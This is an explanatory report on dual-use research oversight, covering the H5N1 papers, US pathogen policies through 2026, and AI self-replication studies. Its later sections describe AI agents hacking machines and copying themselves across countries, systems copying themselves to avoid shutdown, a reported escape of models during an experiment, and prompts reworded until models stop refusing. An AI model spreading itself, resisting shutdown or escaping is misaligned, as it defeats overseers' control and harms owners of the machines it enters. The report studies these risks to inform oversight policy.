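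Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge who also voted against Fouchier's paper, makes a more persuasive criticism in *H5N1* that doesn't depend on anybody's motives. She argues that an agency that has paid for research has an interest in promoting it. NIH had funded both studies, and its staff organized the meeting. Ehrlich describes the members' debate as robust, but proposes replacing the board with an independent commission that has its own staff and budget and sets its own agenda. She adds that confidentiality left the board unable to correct false reports about its work, which damaged its credibility.

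### Publication and the Dutch export license

The US government accepted the board's advice in April, as *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (2012) announced. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on May 2. Fouchier's did not appear in *Science* until June 22, because the Dutch government had told him he needed an export license to send it to the journal.

The Dutch authorities wanted to assess the paper's risks before it appeared, and export control was their only legal tool, according to The Trench's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*. A 2009 European Union regulation restricts the transfer of certain technology outside the EU, including information about making or using listed pathogens such as H5N1. Enemark writes that no European government had previously required a scientist to get a permit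 before submitting a manuscript to an international journal. Fouchier risked up to six years in prison or a fine of €78,000 if he submitted without one. He argued that his work was exempt, but applied under protest after the government held a meeting of international experts on April 23. He received the license four days later.

Fouchier's employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, argued in court that he had never needed an export licence. His lawyer relied on exemptions in the regulation for basic scientific research and for information already in the public domain. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem rejected both arguments. It held that Fouchier's team had gone beyond published methods by identifying which genetic changes mattered, and noted that *Science* was unlikely to have wanted the paper if it contained nothing new. The court also thought that the work was not basic research,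 because making an airborne virus was a practical goal, and that scientists should not decide whether their own research qualified.

The claim to be doing basic research was in tension with the case for publishing. The more immediately useful the findings were to health officials, the harder it was to argue that the research had no practical aim. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch specialist in research ethics, told The Trench that Fouchier called his work fundamental in this dispute but at other times described it as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines.

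An appeal court in Amsterdam set the district court's ruling aside in mid-2015 without deciding whether the law applied. Erasmus had already received its license, so it had suffered no damage, and the lower court should not have heard the case. The government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, that its export control system remained intact. Van der Bruggen said most people took the ruling to mean that scientists still needed a license, and that anyone who disagreed should go to court before applying for one. It also remained unclear whether the rule would cover a paper in a European journal, a question raised in the European Society for Virology's *ESV letter on Gain of function GOF research in Virology* (2015). The question is difficult to answer for an online journal because readers outside the EU can see the paper immediately.

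Dutch officials had faced almost the same choice as the American board. The regulation only let them refuse the license or allow full publication. Enemark proposes a third option, a permit to send the complete findings to named scientists. This would give the full methods to people who could use them, although the researchers would lose some of the career benefit of publishing.

The researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments in January 2012, but it lasted a year. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, recounts that three leading flu researchers called for work to resume once they judged that some countries had met the conditions for doing it safely. The original signatories and one more declared the pause over in January 2013.

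### What the later record shows

Supporters of publication had predicted better surveillance and better vaccines, and there is some evidence of both. In 2012 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiled an inventory of genetic changes for laboratories to look for in H5N1 samples. Two years later, scientists from the CDC and other laboratories in WHO's flu network argued in the journal *mBio* that experiments of this kind had helped them interpret viruses from human cases in Cambodia and choose a candidate vaccine strain. These scientists were defending their own field while its funding was in dispute, but they were also best placed to know whether the experiments had helped. Their laboratories would have been among the first to get vetted access, so restricted sharing could have brought much of the same benefit if it had existed.

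The outbreak of H5N1 in American dairy cattle, which officials confirmed in March 2024, gives more support to the dissenters. When people caught the virus, the CDC sequenced samples and looked for changes associated with adaptation to mammals. This is roughly the use Fouchier and Kawaoka had in mind, although the CDC drew on many studies and the contribution of these two cannot be isolated. But genetic analysis later indicated that the virus had been spreading among cattle for months before anyone identified it, and a list of dangerous mutations is little help when nobody is taking samples. The outbreak did not directly test the ferret findings, since cattle seem to pass the virus on mainly through milking rather than through the air.

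Fouchier had also argued that testing vaccines and drugs in advance could save months in a pandemic. This claim remains untested because there has been no H5N1 pandemic.

Nobody has publicly reported an attack, or an attempted one, that used either paper. This is some evidence against the fear that publication would quickly produce imitators. It is much weaker evidence against the dissenters' claim, which was that the paper would enable misuse in the near term, not that misuse would follow.

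The record so far, 14 years without serious misuse, is compatible with a substantial yearly risk. If publication created a 2% chance of serious misuse every year, the chance of 14 years without any would be 0.98¹⁴, or about 75%. At 5% a year, it would still be about 49%. Most people would consider either risk unacceptable for a virus that might cause a pandemic.

Misuse could also have gone unnoticed. A government that used the papers in a secret weapons program would not announce it, and investigators can struggle to tell a laboratory release from a natural outbreak. At the March meeting, Osterholm had reminded the board of the H1N1 flu that returned in 1977 after a 20-year absence. Many scientists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, but they have never established which.

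If nobody has misused the papers, there are several possible reasons. Kawaoka may have been right that enough information was already public, so the papers added little. Or they may have added a good deal, but to people who lacked the practical skill to use it. Enemark cites research by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on weapons programs, which found that using technical knowledge depends on organization and management that a written method can't supply. Or perhaps nobody capable of making the virus has wanted to. Redacted papers might well have gone unmisused too, so a lack of misuse can't show that the board was right to change its mind.

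## How US policy moved from papers to experiments, 2012 to 2026

By the time the NSABB saw the two H5N1 papers in 2011, the laboratories had already made and stored the altered viruses. Over the next 14 years, the US government wrote a series of policies that dealt mainly with which experiments it would fund and only a little with papers. It released the first on March 29, 2012, the day the board began the meeting at which it voted in favor of publishing the H5N1 papers.

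### Fifteen agents and seven effects

The March 2012 policy covered what HHS calls a well-defined subset of biology. It applied only to projects that used one of 15 listed agents and toxins, such as highly pathogenic avian flu, Ebola virus or the anthrax bacterium. The project also had to be likely to produce one of seven effects, such as making the agent deadlier or easier to spread. These effects resemble the Fink committee's seven kinds of experiment. Akst reported in *Risky Research Review* that federal agencies had to check the proposed and ongoing research they funded against both lists.

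When an agency found dual-use research of concern, it worked with the researchers on a plan to reduce the risk, which could cover how and when they would communicate their results. If that wasn't enough, the agency could ask them to redact their paper voluntarily. It could also classify the research or stop funding it (Aftergood, 2012, *New Policy on Mitigating Risks of Bio Research*). These powers are most useful before the work begins, because a virus the laboratory has already made still exists after the grant ends.

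In 2014, the U.S. government's *Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* made universities and other institutions responsible for the first stage of oversight. It kept the same two lists. Scientists working with a listed agent had to consider whether their work might produce any of the seven effects and refer the work to a committee of at least five people at their institution. If the committee decided the work was of concern, the institution had 90 days to send the funding agency a draft plan for reducing the risk. The policy leaned toward openness, since a finding of concern "does not mean that the research should not be conducted or communicated."

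The government had asked the public whether institutions should review proposals before sending them to a funding agency. According to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014), eight of the 13 comments on this point objected that much of the reviewing would be wasted because agencies reject many proposals. The government dropped the idea but still required a review by the time the research began. Another commenter suggested scrapping the list of agents and reviewing any research that might have one of the seven effects. The government kept the list because many institutions had never done this kind of review, and said it would reconsider later.

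### The funding pause and the 2017 framework

In October 2014, after several safety lapses at federal laboratories, the government paused new funding for gain-of-function experiments on flu, SARS and MERS viruses. The NSABB, which had last advised on two manuscripts, now had to advise on a class of experiments. According to NSABB (2016), the contractor Gryphon Scientific analyzed the risks and benefits, the board would make recommendations, and the White House would then lead the writing of a policy to replace the pause.

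The result was the P3CO framework of 2017, named for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight." It covered proposals for research that could reasonably be expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. A committee in the health department reviewed these proposals before NIH could fund them. Whether a proposal needed review depended on what the pathogen could do, so a virus nobody had thought to list could still qualify. The reviewers also had to expect the researchers to communicate their results responsibly.

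NIH referred few projects to the committee, and the public didn't know who sat on it or what it discussed. U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group critical of this research, relays these complaints from the NSABB in *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*. NIH was deciding which of its own projects needed outside scrutiny, much the same conflict of interest that Ehrlich had complained about after the H5N1 vote.

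The pandemic exposed another weakness. A rule that required high virulence might not have covered research on a virus like the one that causes Covid, which killed a small share of the people it infected but spread so widely that it devastated the world. The 2012 list included no coronaviruses. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) report that the NSABB proposed extending review to pathogens without a high fatality rate. The board also discussed software that could work out how to make a pathogen spread faster. In January 2023 it voted for stricter rules (The San Juan Daily Star, *Expert panel votes for stricter rules on risky virus research*).

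### A replacement that never took effect

In May 2024 the Office of Science and Technology Policy combined the 2012, 2014 and 2017 rules into one policy with two categories. The first covered dual-use research of concern, with a longer list of agents. The second covered research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, which a federal department had to review as well as the institution. The policy kept the plans for reducing risk, including the risk from communicating results. More studies would need special review than before, though Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* describes the policy as narrower than an earlier proposal that had alarmed many scientists. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has pressed for tighter rules since the bird flu experiments, gave it an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was clearer than the old guidance,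 but he was disappointed that the government would not give the public detailed information about risky projects.

The people who would have to apply the policy found it much less clear. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports on a two-day workshop in October 2024 with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers. Participants supported the policy's goals, but one said that those responsible for carrying it out "literally don't know how to apply this." Others expected different institutions to read the same rules differently. They also worried that research would move to places with less regulation, since the policy covered only federally funded work. The organizers had recruited the participants through professional networks, and nobody had yet tried to run the policy, so the workshop shows only what problems experienced staff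 expected.

On May 5, 2025, the day before the policy was to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that it was unclear whether the older policies still applied in the meantime. NIH announced in its *Implementation Update* that it would no longer accept applications for "dangerous gain-of-function research." In June it told grant recipients that it would end its support for such work in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend the rest, according to a notice that the University of Maine reproduces. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reports in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that 40 projects were paused, about half of them on tuberculosis.

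The replacement was due in early September 2025. The White House approved it the following July.

### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) has no list of agents. It covers any microorganism, infectious material or biologically derived toxin that can cause harm, and it prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research anywhere in the world. Research falls under the ban if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes, and if it "could result in significant negative societal consequences." The outcomes are:

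- making an agent's effects more harmful;
- disrupting immunity to it or the effectiveness of a vaccine;
- making it resistant to useful drugs and other treatments, or harder to detect;
- making it more stable or easier to spread;
- changing which species or tissues it can infect;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an agent that is extinct or that people have eradicated.

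The first outcome includes creating mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things. Otherwise the outcomes closely follow the seven effects in the 2012 policy. Under that policy, an experiment with a listed agent got a review if it was likely to produce one of those effects. Now such an experiment can't get federal money if the consequences could be serious enough.

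So the second condition matters a great deal. For example, biologists routinely make laboratory bacteria resistant to an antibiotic so they can pick out the cells that have taken up a new gene. That might match the third outcome but is very unlikely to harm society. The policy's examples of significant consequences include an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals and losses to agriculture. The definition also mentions an "information hazard," so reviewers can consider the danger of the knowledge an experiment would produce as well as that of the organism.

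Potential dangerous gain-of-function research is a category between banned and ordinary research. It covers experiments that may not lead to one of the outcomes but that experts think have more than a trivial chance of doing so. Scientists applying for federal money must state in writing whether their work falls into this category or the banned one. If it might, they and a committee at their institution assess the risks and benefits and write a plan to ensure no banned research takes place. A single review body for the whole government then makes a recommendation to the funding agency, normally within 90 days, though it can do so within 30 days for emergencies and national security.

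The policy calls this an "independent third-party review body." Its members must have no conflicts of interest, and it will publish an annual report, which addresses some of the complaints about P3CO. It can also audit up to a quarter of scientists' statements that their work was not covered. But the funding agencies set up the body, government officials sit on it, and an agency makes the final decision about each grant. Ehrlich had wanted a commission with its own staff and budget.

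Scientists who realize that their work may fall under the ban must stop it immediately and notify their institution and funding agency within 24 hours. If they fail to recognize or report such work, they can lose their current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. The government may also hold their institution responsible. Institutions must accept that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. That wording comes from the False Claims Act, which the government uses to recover money obtained dishonestly.

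### A short paragraph on publishing and another on AI

The policy deals with journals in one short paragraph. If a journal asks authors to identify such research in their cover letters, the authors must describe the precautions they took and any conditions on how they handle information. Journals "should consider" setting up their own review procedures, and editors "could consider" reviewing such papers more strictly. A project's plan for reducing risk can include telling publishers about the work before submitting a manuscript. ASPR, the government's health preparedness agency, adds in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* that the policy is not meant to impede publishing. The policy does not create a way to share sensitive details with vetted scientists, though both the majority and the minority of the NSABB had urgently requested one in 2012.

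Purely computational research, including the use of software to design new forms of biological agents, is exempt unless it involves foreign entities of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify an agent from such a design. The White House will also set up a group to monitor developments where biology and AI meet. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* contrasts this monitoring with an outright ban.

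The policy presumably draws the line there because a design can't infect anyone, but a design is also much easier to copy than a virus. Someone could do the computational work with federal money, publish it, and leave the laboratory work to a reader who has no federal grant and isn't covered by the ban. The policy's general warning against releasing information that compromises national security might discourage this, but the policy doesn't set up any review of such papers.

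### Mixed reviews and unfinished rules

Scientists who support this kind of research disliked the policy. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports the American Society for Microbiology's objection that the broad categories would impede the country's response to outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and training instead. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy was intended to "put a chill" on anything to do with infectious diseases.

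Lipsitch's reaction is more informative because he has wanted stricter controls for years. In SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), he says that the ways officials could implement the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive." Both readings of the text are plausible. A strict official could decide that almost any work on drug resistance might have serious consequences, while a lenient one could accept scientists' assurances that their own work won't. Scientists have a strong interest in giving those assurances.

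NIH paused the tuberculosis projects under the 2025 order, before the new review body existed. Critics point out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so these studies seem unlikely to start a pandemic. The pause suggests that officials may lean toward strictness, although the review body may still let some of the studies continue.

Agencies had until mid-October to create that body and until mid-November to issue guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps flagged projects on hold until both are in place. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes with entries as late as November 16, 2026, still lists those projects as paused and advises institutions to watch for guidance.

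The 2026 policy doesn't mention the NSABB, so the board has no role in the new system, though the policy doesn't abolish it. Under the 2014 policy, the government could still convene the board to advise on particularly complex cases, and the board's recommendations helped shape the 2017 framework and the 2024 policy. The new review body will examine individual proposals, but no federal body is specifically assigned to advise on finished manuscripts, which is what the NSABB became known for.

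### The case for reviewing before the experiment

In 2004 the Fink committee had recommended reviewing proposals, and the H5N1 dispute shows why. Once a dangerous organism exists, it can escape or someone can steal it, whether or not a journal prints the methods. Reviewers have few choices by then, and in March 2012 the NSABB had only two. Before an experiment, they can ask for a weakened strain or a better laboratory, or ask whether a safer method would answer the same question, a test that the board wanted to make tougher. The scientists also have less to lose before the experiment because they haven't yet spent years on the work.

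Early review has a serious weakness because nobody knows the result yet. Reviewers may block harmless work because it sounds frightening, or approve an experiment that turns out to be dangerous. The 2014 policy acknowledged that biology produces unanticipated results, and both it and the 2026 policy require scientists to keep reassessing their projects. Reassessment helps scientists decide when to stop, but it doesn't settle what they should do with a surprising result they already have. The 2026 policy provides little more than a cover letter for handling such results.

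### What carries over to AI agents

None of these policies covers AI agents that break into computers, but research on such agents can also create a danger before anything is published, just as a virus stored in a lab freezer does. If a team writes a harness that lets an open-weight model copy itself from one machine to another, a thief could take the harness or a colleague could carelessly share it, even if the team never publishes. The agent might also escape during the experiment, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026. A reviewer who sees the plan before work begins can require an isolated network and limit who holds the code. The team can also agree on what it will publish before it has an exciting result to protect.

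Refusing permission makes less sense for AI than for biology. A new virus may never exist if nobody makes it, but an open-weight model already has its abilities, so blocking a test may only keep defenders from learning about them. Early review is therefore better suited to changing how a team runs an experiment than to preventing it. It would also have to be faster than in biology, where the review body has 90 days to consider a single proposal, about as long as open-weight models take to catch up with the best public closed ones.

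The exemption for computational work doesn't transfer to AI agents. In biology, the rules still apply at a later step, when someone makes the organism. AI agents have no such step because the software is ready to use once it works, so a rule that exempted computational research would exempt all research on them.

With a list of biological agents, a scientist can tell immediately whether a rule applies, but the list misses whatever its writers didn't foresee. A list of AI models would go out of date much faster, and it would leave out the harness. The seven effects have lasted better, with few changes from 2012 to 2026. An equivalent list for AI might include self-replication and attacking a network without human help.

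That list would still cover many harmless studies, such as one in which an agent copies itself between two virtual machines using passwords the researchers gave it. Reviewers would also have to judge the consequences, and the 2024 workshop suggests that they would disagree. The judgment may be harder than in biology, because the harm an agent could do depends on how well other people have secured their computers, which changes from month to month. Published examples of studies that do and don't need review would help, and the workshop's participants asked for such examples in their own field. Researchers could then use a short list of abilities to decide when to ask for a review, and reviewers would assess the consequences.

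### When the work needs no grant

Every US policy since 2012 has worked mainly through federal money. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2023) argued in its comments on revising the rules that they should apply to every institution, because the risk to the public is the same whoever funds the research. The 2026 policy meets part of this recommendation. An institution that receives any federal life-science funding must check all its life-science research and report dangerous projects that have other sponsors. An institution that receives none is "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, and may find it harder to get federal money later if it doesn't. The government acknowledges that banning all such research would need new legislation.

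The main bill in Congress wouldn't close this gap. The Risky Research Review Act would transfer NIH's power to fund gain-of-function research to an independent panel, which Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) says the president would appoint. The panel would have no authority over people who don't apply for grants. A Senate committee approved one version of the bill in 2024, and the U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) reached the Senate's calendar in September 2025.

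Grant conditions could affect a university laboratory that studies AI agents, because the university probably depends on federal money for other things. They would have little effect on a startup, a foreign company or a hobbyist. A private organization could afford work on the scale of the Firefox experiments without a grant.

In biology, the government can also act through the companies that sell synthetic DNA. In November 2026, NIH issued guidance that requires its grant recipients, by July 13, 2027, to buy from suppliers that follow the government's screening policy. This requirement also depends on federal funding, but a supplier could screen every customer. In June 2026, technology executives and scientists, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, called on lawmakers to require screening and record-keeping for online DNA orders.

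Companies that rent out computers are AI's nearest equivalent to DNA suppliers. They can check who their customers are and shut down an account after a complaint, but screening the work itself would be much harder. A DNA supplier can compare the sequence a customer orders with those of known pathogens, whereas a computing company may see only that a customer is running a popular open-weight model, as thousands of others are. A team with enough hardware of its own doesn't have to rent any, but its employer or private funder could still insist on a review, and it will probably need a website to host its code if it wants to release it.

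## Self-replication studies, one of them released with its code

Since late 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, the American group Palisade Research and the AI company Anthropic have each warned that AI models anyone can download are becoming able to copy themselves. The experiments behind these similar warnings differ a great deal. In some, the copy ran on the same computer as the original, and in others, the model that did the copying installed a different model. Readers can learn of these differences only from the details a team publishes, so the studies help show how much detail outsiders need to judge a warning.

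### Fudan's red line

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, tested two open-weight models with about 70 billion parameters each, one from Meta and one from Alibaba. They put each model in a harness, told it to replicate itself and left it to work. Meta's model produced a separate working copy in five of ten trials, and Alibaba's did so in nine of ten. In this debate, a "red line" is an ability that people think no AI system should have. OpenAI and Google had recently reported that their own, stronger models could not replicate themselves.

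Ten trials are enough to show that something can happen, but too few to estimate precisely how often it does. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 24% to 76% with five successes in ten trials, and about 60% to 98% with nine. The difference between the two models could easily be due to chance.

In the trials that the team counted, the copy ran on the same machine as the original. The researchers had first used two computers on a local network and saw the system copy itself from one to the other, but they moved to a single isolated machine because of the possible security risk. In both setups, the agent already had access to the computer it copied itself onto, so it did not have to find the machine, break into it or pay for it.

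The abstract adds that the systems could copy themselves to avoid shutdown. In that test, the system was following an instruction, written into the researchers' code, to replicate when someone tried to stop it. Pan and colleagues explain this in the body of the paper, so a careful reader can correct the impression the abstract gives.

They also printed the complete log of one successful trial, with some folder names masked, "for rigor and scientific integrity." A skeptic can use a log like this to check whether the model worked out the steps itself. But the team chose which run to print, and a single successful run isn't enough to confirm a success rate.

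*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai et al., 2025) extended the work to 32 systems, each combining the same harness with a different model. The team concluded that 11 of them could replicate themselves. One of the 11 used a model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer, and succeeded in 10% of its trials, while a model with 123 billion parameters succeeded in 70%. The team also reported cases in which a system detected during an unrelated task that someone was about to shut it down, and copied itself without being told to.

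The 2025 study defines self-replication as making a separate, running copy on a target device that the system "has access to." Critics think this leaves out the hard part. Palisade's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier work gave the agent access to its target from the start. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* cites a September 2025 study arguing that the ability to make a copy does not by itself make a system dangerous, and that its autonomy, persistence and objectives, and the tools and networks it can reach, matter far more.

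Black, Stickland and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute used a broader definition of autonomous replication, with four parts: obtaining resources, getting model weights out of their developer's control, setting up copies on new computers and keeping them running for long periods. They tested five leading models and found no credible threat of self-replication yet, although the models completed many of the component tasks and were improving rapidly. This doesn't contradict the Fudan results, because Pan and colleagues had mainly tested one of the four parts. The Fudan team's claim is correct under its own definition, but most people who read that AI has "surpassed the self-replicating red line" would assume that it can spread to computers it hasn't been given access to.

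### The case for releasing a harness

The two sides could not easily find out why the Fudan results differed from those of OpenAI and Google. Pan and colleagues said they had largely followed the companies' methods but changed the harness slightly. They complained in 2025 that the companies had disclosed too little about their own harnesses for anyone to reproduce the tests. If a small change in the harness turns failure into success, the companies' reassuring results might be due more to their harnesses than to the limits of their models.

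This is a strong argument for openness, and it applies to reassuring results as well as alarming ones. A company that tests its own product has an interest in finding it safe. Publishing a harness that failed also helps criminals less than publishing one that worked, although a newer model might succeed with the same harness.

Pan and colleagues wrote that they were releasing their own harness, which they described as generic, with no special features for dangerous abilities. They hoped this would help later researchers and encourage more transparency. Anyone who disputes the count of 11 systems can therefore inspect the software behind it. A reader could still accept every trial but object to the definition of self-replication, a disagreement the code can't settle.

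### What Palisade's agents did

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade reported a self-replication study that added a break-in. In each of more than 1,000 runs, an agent had to hack into a computer, copy a model and its harness onto it, and get the copy to answer questions. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 27 billion parameters, succeeded 33% of the time. A somewhat older Alibaba model with 122 billion parameters succeeded 19% of the time, and Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81% of the time.

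That last figure does not measure self-replication. An agent running on a closed model cannot access the model's weights, so Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 each installed a copy of Alibaba's larger model instead. Air and colleagues included the closed models to estimate what open-weight models might achieve once they caught up.

In a separate experiment, the team started the 27-billion-parameter model on a rented machine in Canada and did not intervene again. The agent broke into a machine in the United States and set up a copy, which attacked a machine in Finland. The copy in Finland then attacked a machine in India. Each machine had a different weakness, and the whole sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The team then stopped the experiment, although the last copy was working and could have continued.

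One success like this shows that a chain is possible but not that it is likely. If the model succeeded at each step as often as it did in the main experiment, it would complete three steps in a row only about 4% of the time (0.33³). So it matters whether the team started one chain or twenty-five. Air and colleagues write that they launched the agent once, which a skeptic could check in detailed records of the runs.

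Air and colleagues acknowledge that the targets were easy. They built the target websites themselves and gave each a single weakness that was not hard to exploit. The sites had none of the defenses a real company would use, and they exposed login details in a way that real sites rarely do. The researchers also told the agent which machine to attack. A target needed powerful graphics processors to run a copy, and few computers on the internet have them. The researchers think finding machines that are both suitable and vulnerable would probably be the main obstacle in the real world.

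News coverage reported some of these limits. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self replicate onto new machines* (2026) mentioned the planted flaws but called the study the first known demonstration of autonomous AI self-replication. Fudan's team had claimed that first 17 months earlier, and Air and colleagues had claimed only to be the first to combine the hacking with the copying.

### Counting the refusals

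The Palisade percentages leave out runs in which the model refused to take part. Because the team published the counts, anyone can put those runs back in:

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success without refusals | Success over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Alibaba's 122-billion-parameter model | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
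| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

Leaving out refusals makes sense when measuring what an open-weight model can do, because users can retrain it not to refuse. It makes less sense for a closed model, whose users can reword a request but cannot retrain the model as freely. Air and colleagues emphasize that the 27-billion-parameter model matched GPT-5.4 at 33% with refusals left out. Over all runs, it did nearly twice as well as GPT-5.4, mainly because GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time.

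A skeptic can do this arithmetic without any of Palisade's code. A paper that withheld the harness and prompts could still include the same table and would help a criminal very little.

### Anthropic's warning about household devices

Palisade's copies needed expensive processors. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 12, 2026) considers whether models could spread among cheap devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes. It warns that people would struggle to stop such a system, since the copies would be scattered across many devices and no single switch would turn them all off.

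The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports three main results. A model with 9 billion parameters got another model running on eight of the nine kinds of hardware the researchers tried. The researchers themselves ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 inexpensive TV boxes, where it produced 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a word or part of one, so an answer of 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, completed the full copying cycle on an isolated network of eight machines that imitated Android devices. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the fifth, according to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026). No other open-weight model the team tested completed the cycle.

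Each result covers only part of what a self-spreading household AI would need. GLM-5.2 was too large for the imitation devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a model with only 8 billion parameters. The devices also required no login. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) describes the tests as simplified, with some security steps removed. Zhou and Freeman acknowledged that real devices would be harder, and called their result an upper bound on real-world success.

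Zhou and Freeman's forecast covers models with up to 30 billion parameters, which could already complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. If small models kept improving at their historical rate, Zhou and Freeman expected them to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026, a date they called a rough estimate. They thought small self-replicating systems might be possible soon after. A small model could fulfil the forecast by passing the simplified test, which would not show that it could get past a password.

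They also expected such a system to spread slowly, taking days to double its number of copies. If doubling took three days, one copy would become a million in about two months (20 doublings), assuming nobody removed any. Defenders who noticed the spread would have some time to respond.

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency, and that Anthropic had engineered the setup to succeed. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register raised similar objections. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, was more sympathetic and called the post a reminder to watch for thresholds in ability.

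Kurtzer is right about self-replication in the strict sense, because GLM-5.2 installed a different model. He is also largely right about hacking, since the machines required no login. But these facts weaken the forecast less than they might seem, because Palisade had already shown open-weight models breaking into easy targets and copying their own weights. The forecast's weaker points are its assumptions that progress will continue at the same rate and that a small model can carry out every step on a very slow device. Anthropic sells competing closed models, which gives readers more reason to want its results checked independently.

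### What skeptics and defenders gained from the code

Palisade released its experimental setup, including the code and prompts, along with records of its runs. It announced this in the paper's main text without giving a reason there. The best justification is probably the one Pan and colleagues gave in 2025, that outsiders cannot properly check a test without the harness.

A skeptic who has the whole setup can change one condition at a time. Someone who thinks Palisade made the targets too easy can add a defense, use a harder weakness or stop telling the agent where to attack, and see how far the success rate falls. The prompts let a reader check the team's statement that it gave the agent in the four-machine chain no attack code and no information about later targets. In the Anthropic case, a rerun with passwords would show how much the result depended on the missing logins, which neither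 Kurtzer nor Anthropic can establish by argument.

Even so, the critics quoted in the press did not need the code to assess the study. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that Palisade's agent had performed a series of fairly standard intrusion tasks. Experts the site interviewed also said that moving such large files around a company's network would create a lot of suspicious traffic. Watkins considered the threat less urgent for now than ransomware or stolen passwords but took the study as a warning of where those threats were heading. The critics based these judgments on the description of the experiment and the size of the files, which Palisade could have published without releasing any working code. Critics of Anthropic's study likewise relied on limits that Zhou and Freeman had stated themselves.

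Defenders have a better case for getting the code and records. Air and colleagues found that the agent copied files and set up the new model differently from run to run, so an alarm based on one example might miss the next. A security company could use many examples to build a better alarm, then run the agent on a test network to see whether the alarm goes off. This is more valuable because the agent is fast. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion.

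But only a fairly small group needs to do this work, mostly security companies and organizations with many powerful processors. Palisade could have given them the material through vetted access. Most other defenders can act on the finding alone. For example, a manufacturer can stop shipping every TV box with the same password without having a working AI worm. 量子位 reports that Zhou and Freeman suggested watching for unusually large data transfers to household devices and making the devices harder to break into. It also cites a British law against weak default passwords.

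There is little evidence that these warnings prompted protective action. The clearest changes at the AI companies relaxed their treatment of self-replication. According to Air and colleagues, OpenAI moved it into a research category that no longer delays a model's release, and Anthropic's 2026 safety policy dropped it from the abilities that trigger stronger safeguards. Both changes came after Fudan's 2024 paper but before Palisade's release, so they are evidence only that Fudan's warning had not persuaded these two companies.

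### What the code might add for misusers

The hacking part of Palisade's release would be of limited use to a criminal. The team planted the weaknesses in websites it had built, so knowing how to exploit them doesn't give access to any real company's computers. The team also did not test whether the agent could find suitable machines on the internet, which Air and colleagues think would be the hardest step.

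The copying part is easier to reuse because an intruder needs it after any successful break-in. Air and colleagues describe the copying, not the hacking, as their main contribution. They also tried 22 versions of the instructions and found that a model that refused a task might accept it when it was worded differently. Someone with the prompts and records could skip much of this trial and error. Alibaba could also use the material, but only to make its next model refuse more consistently.

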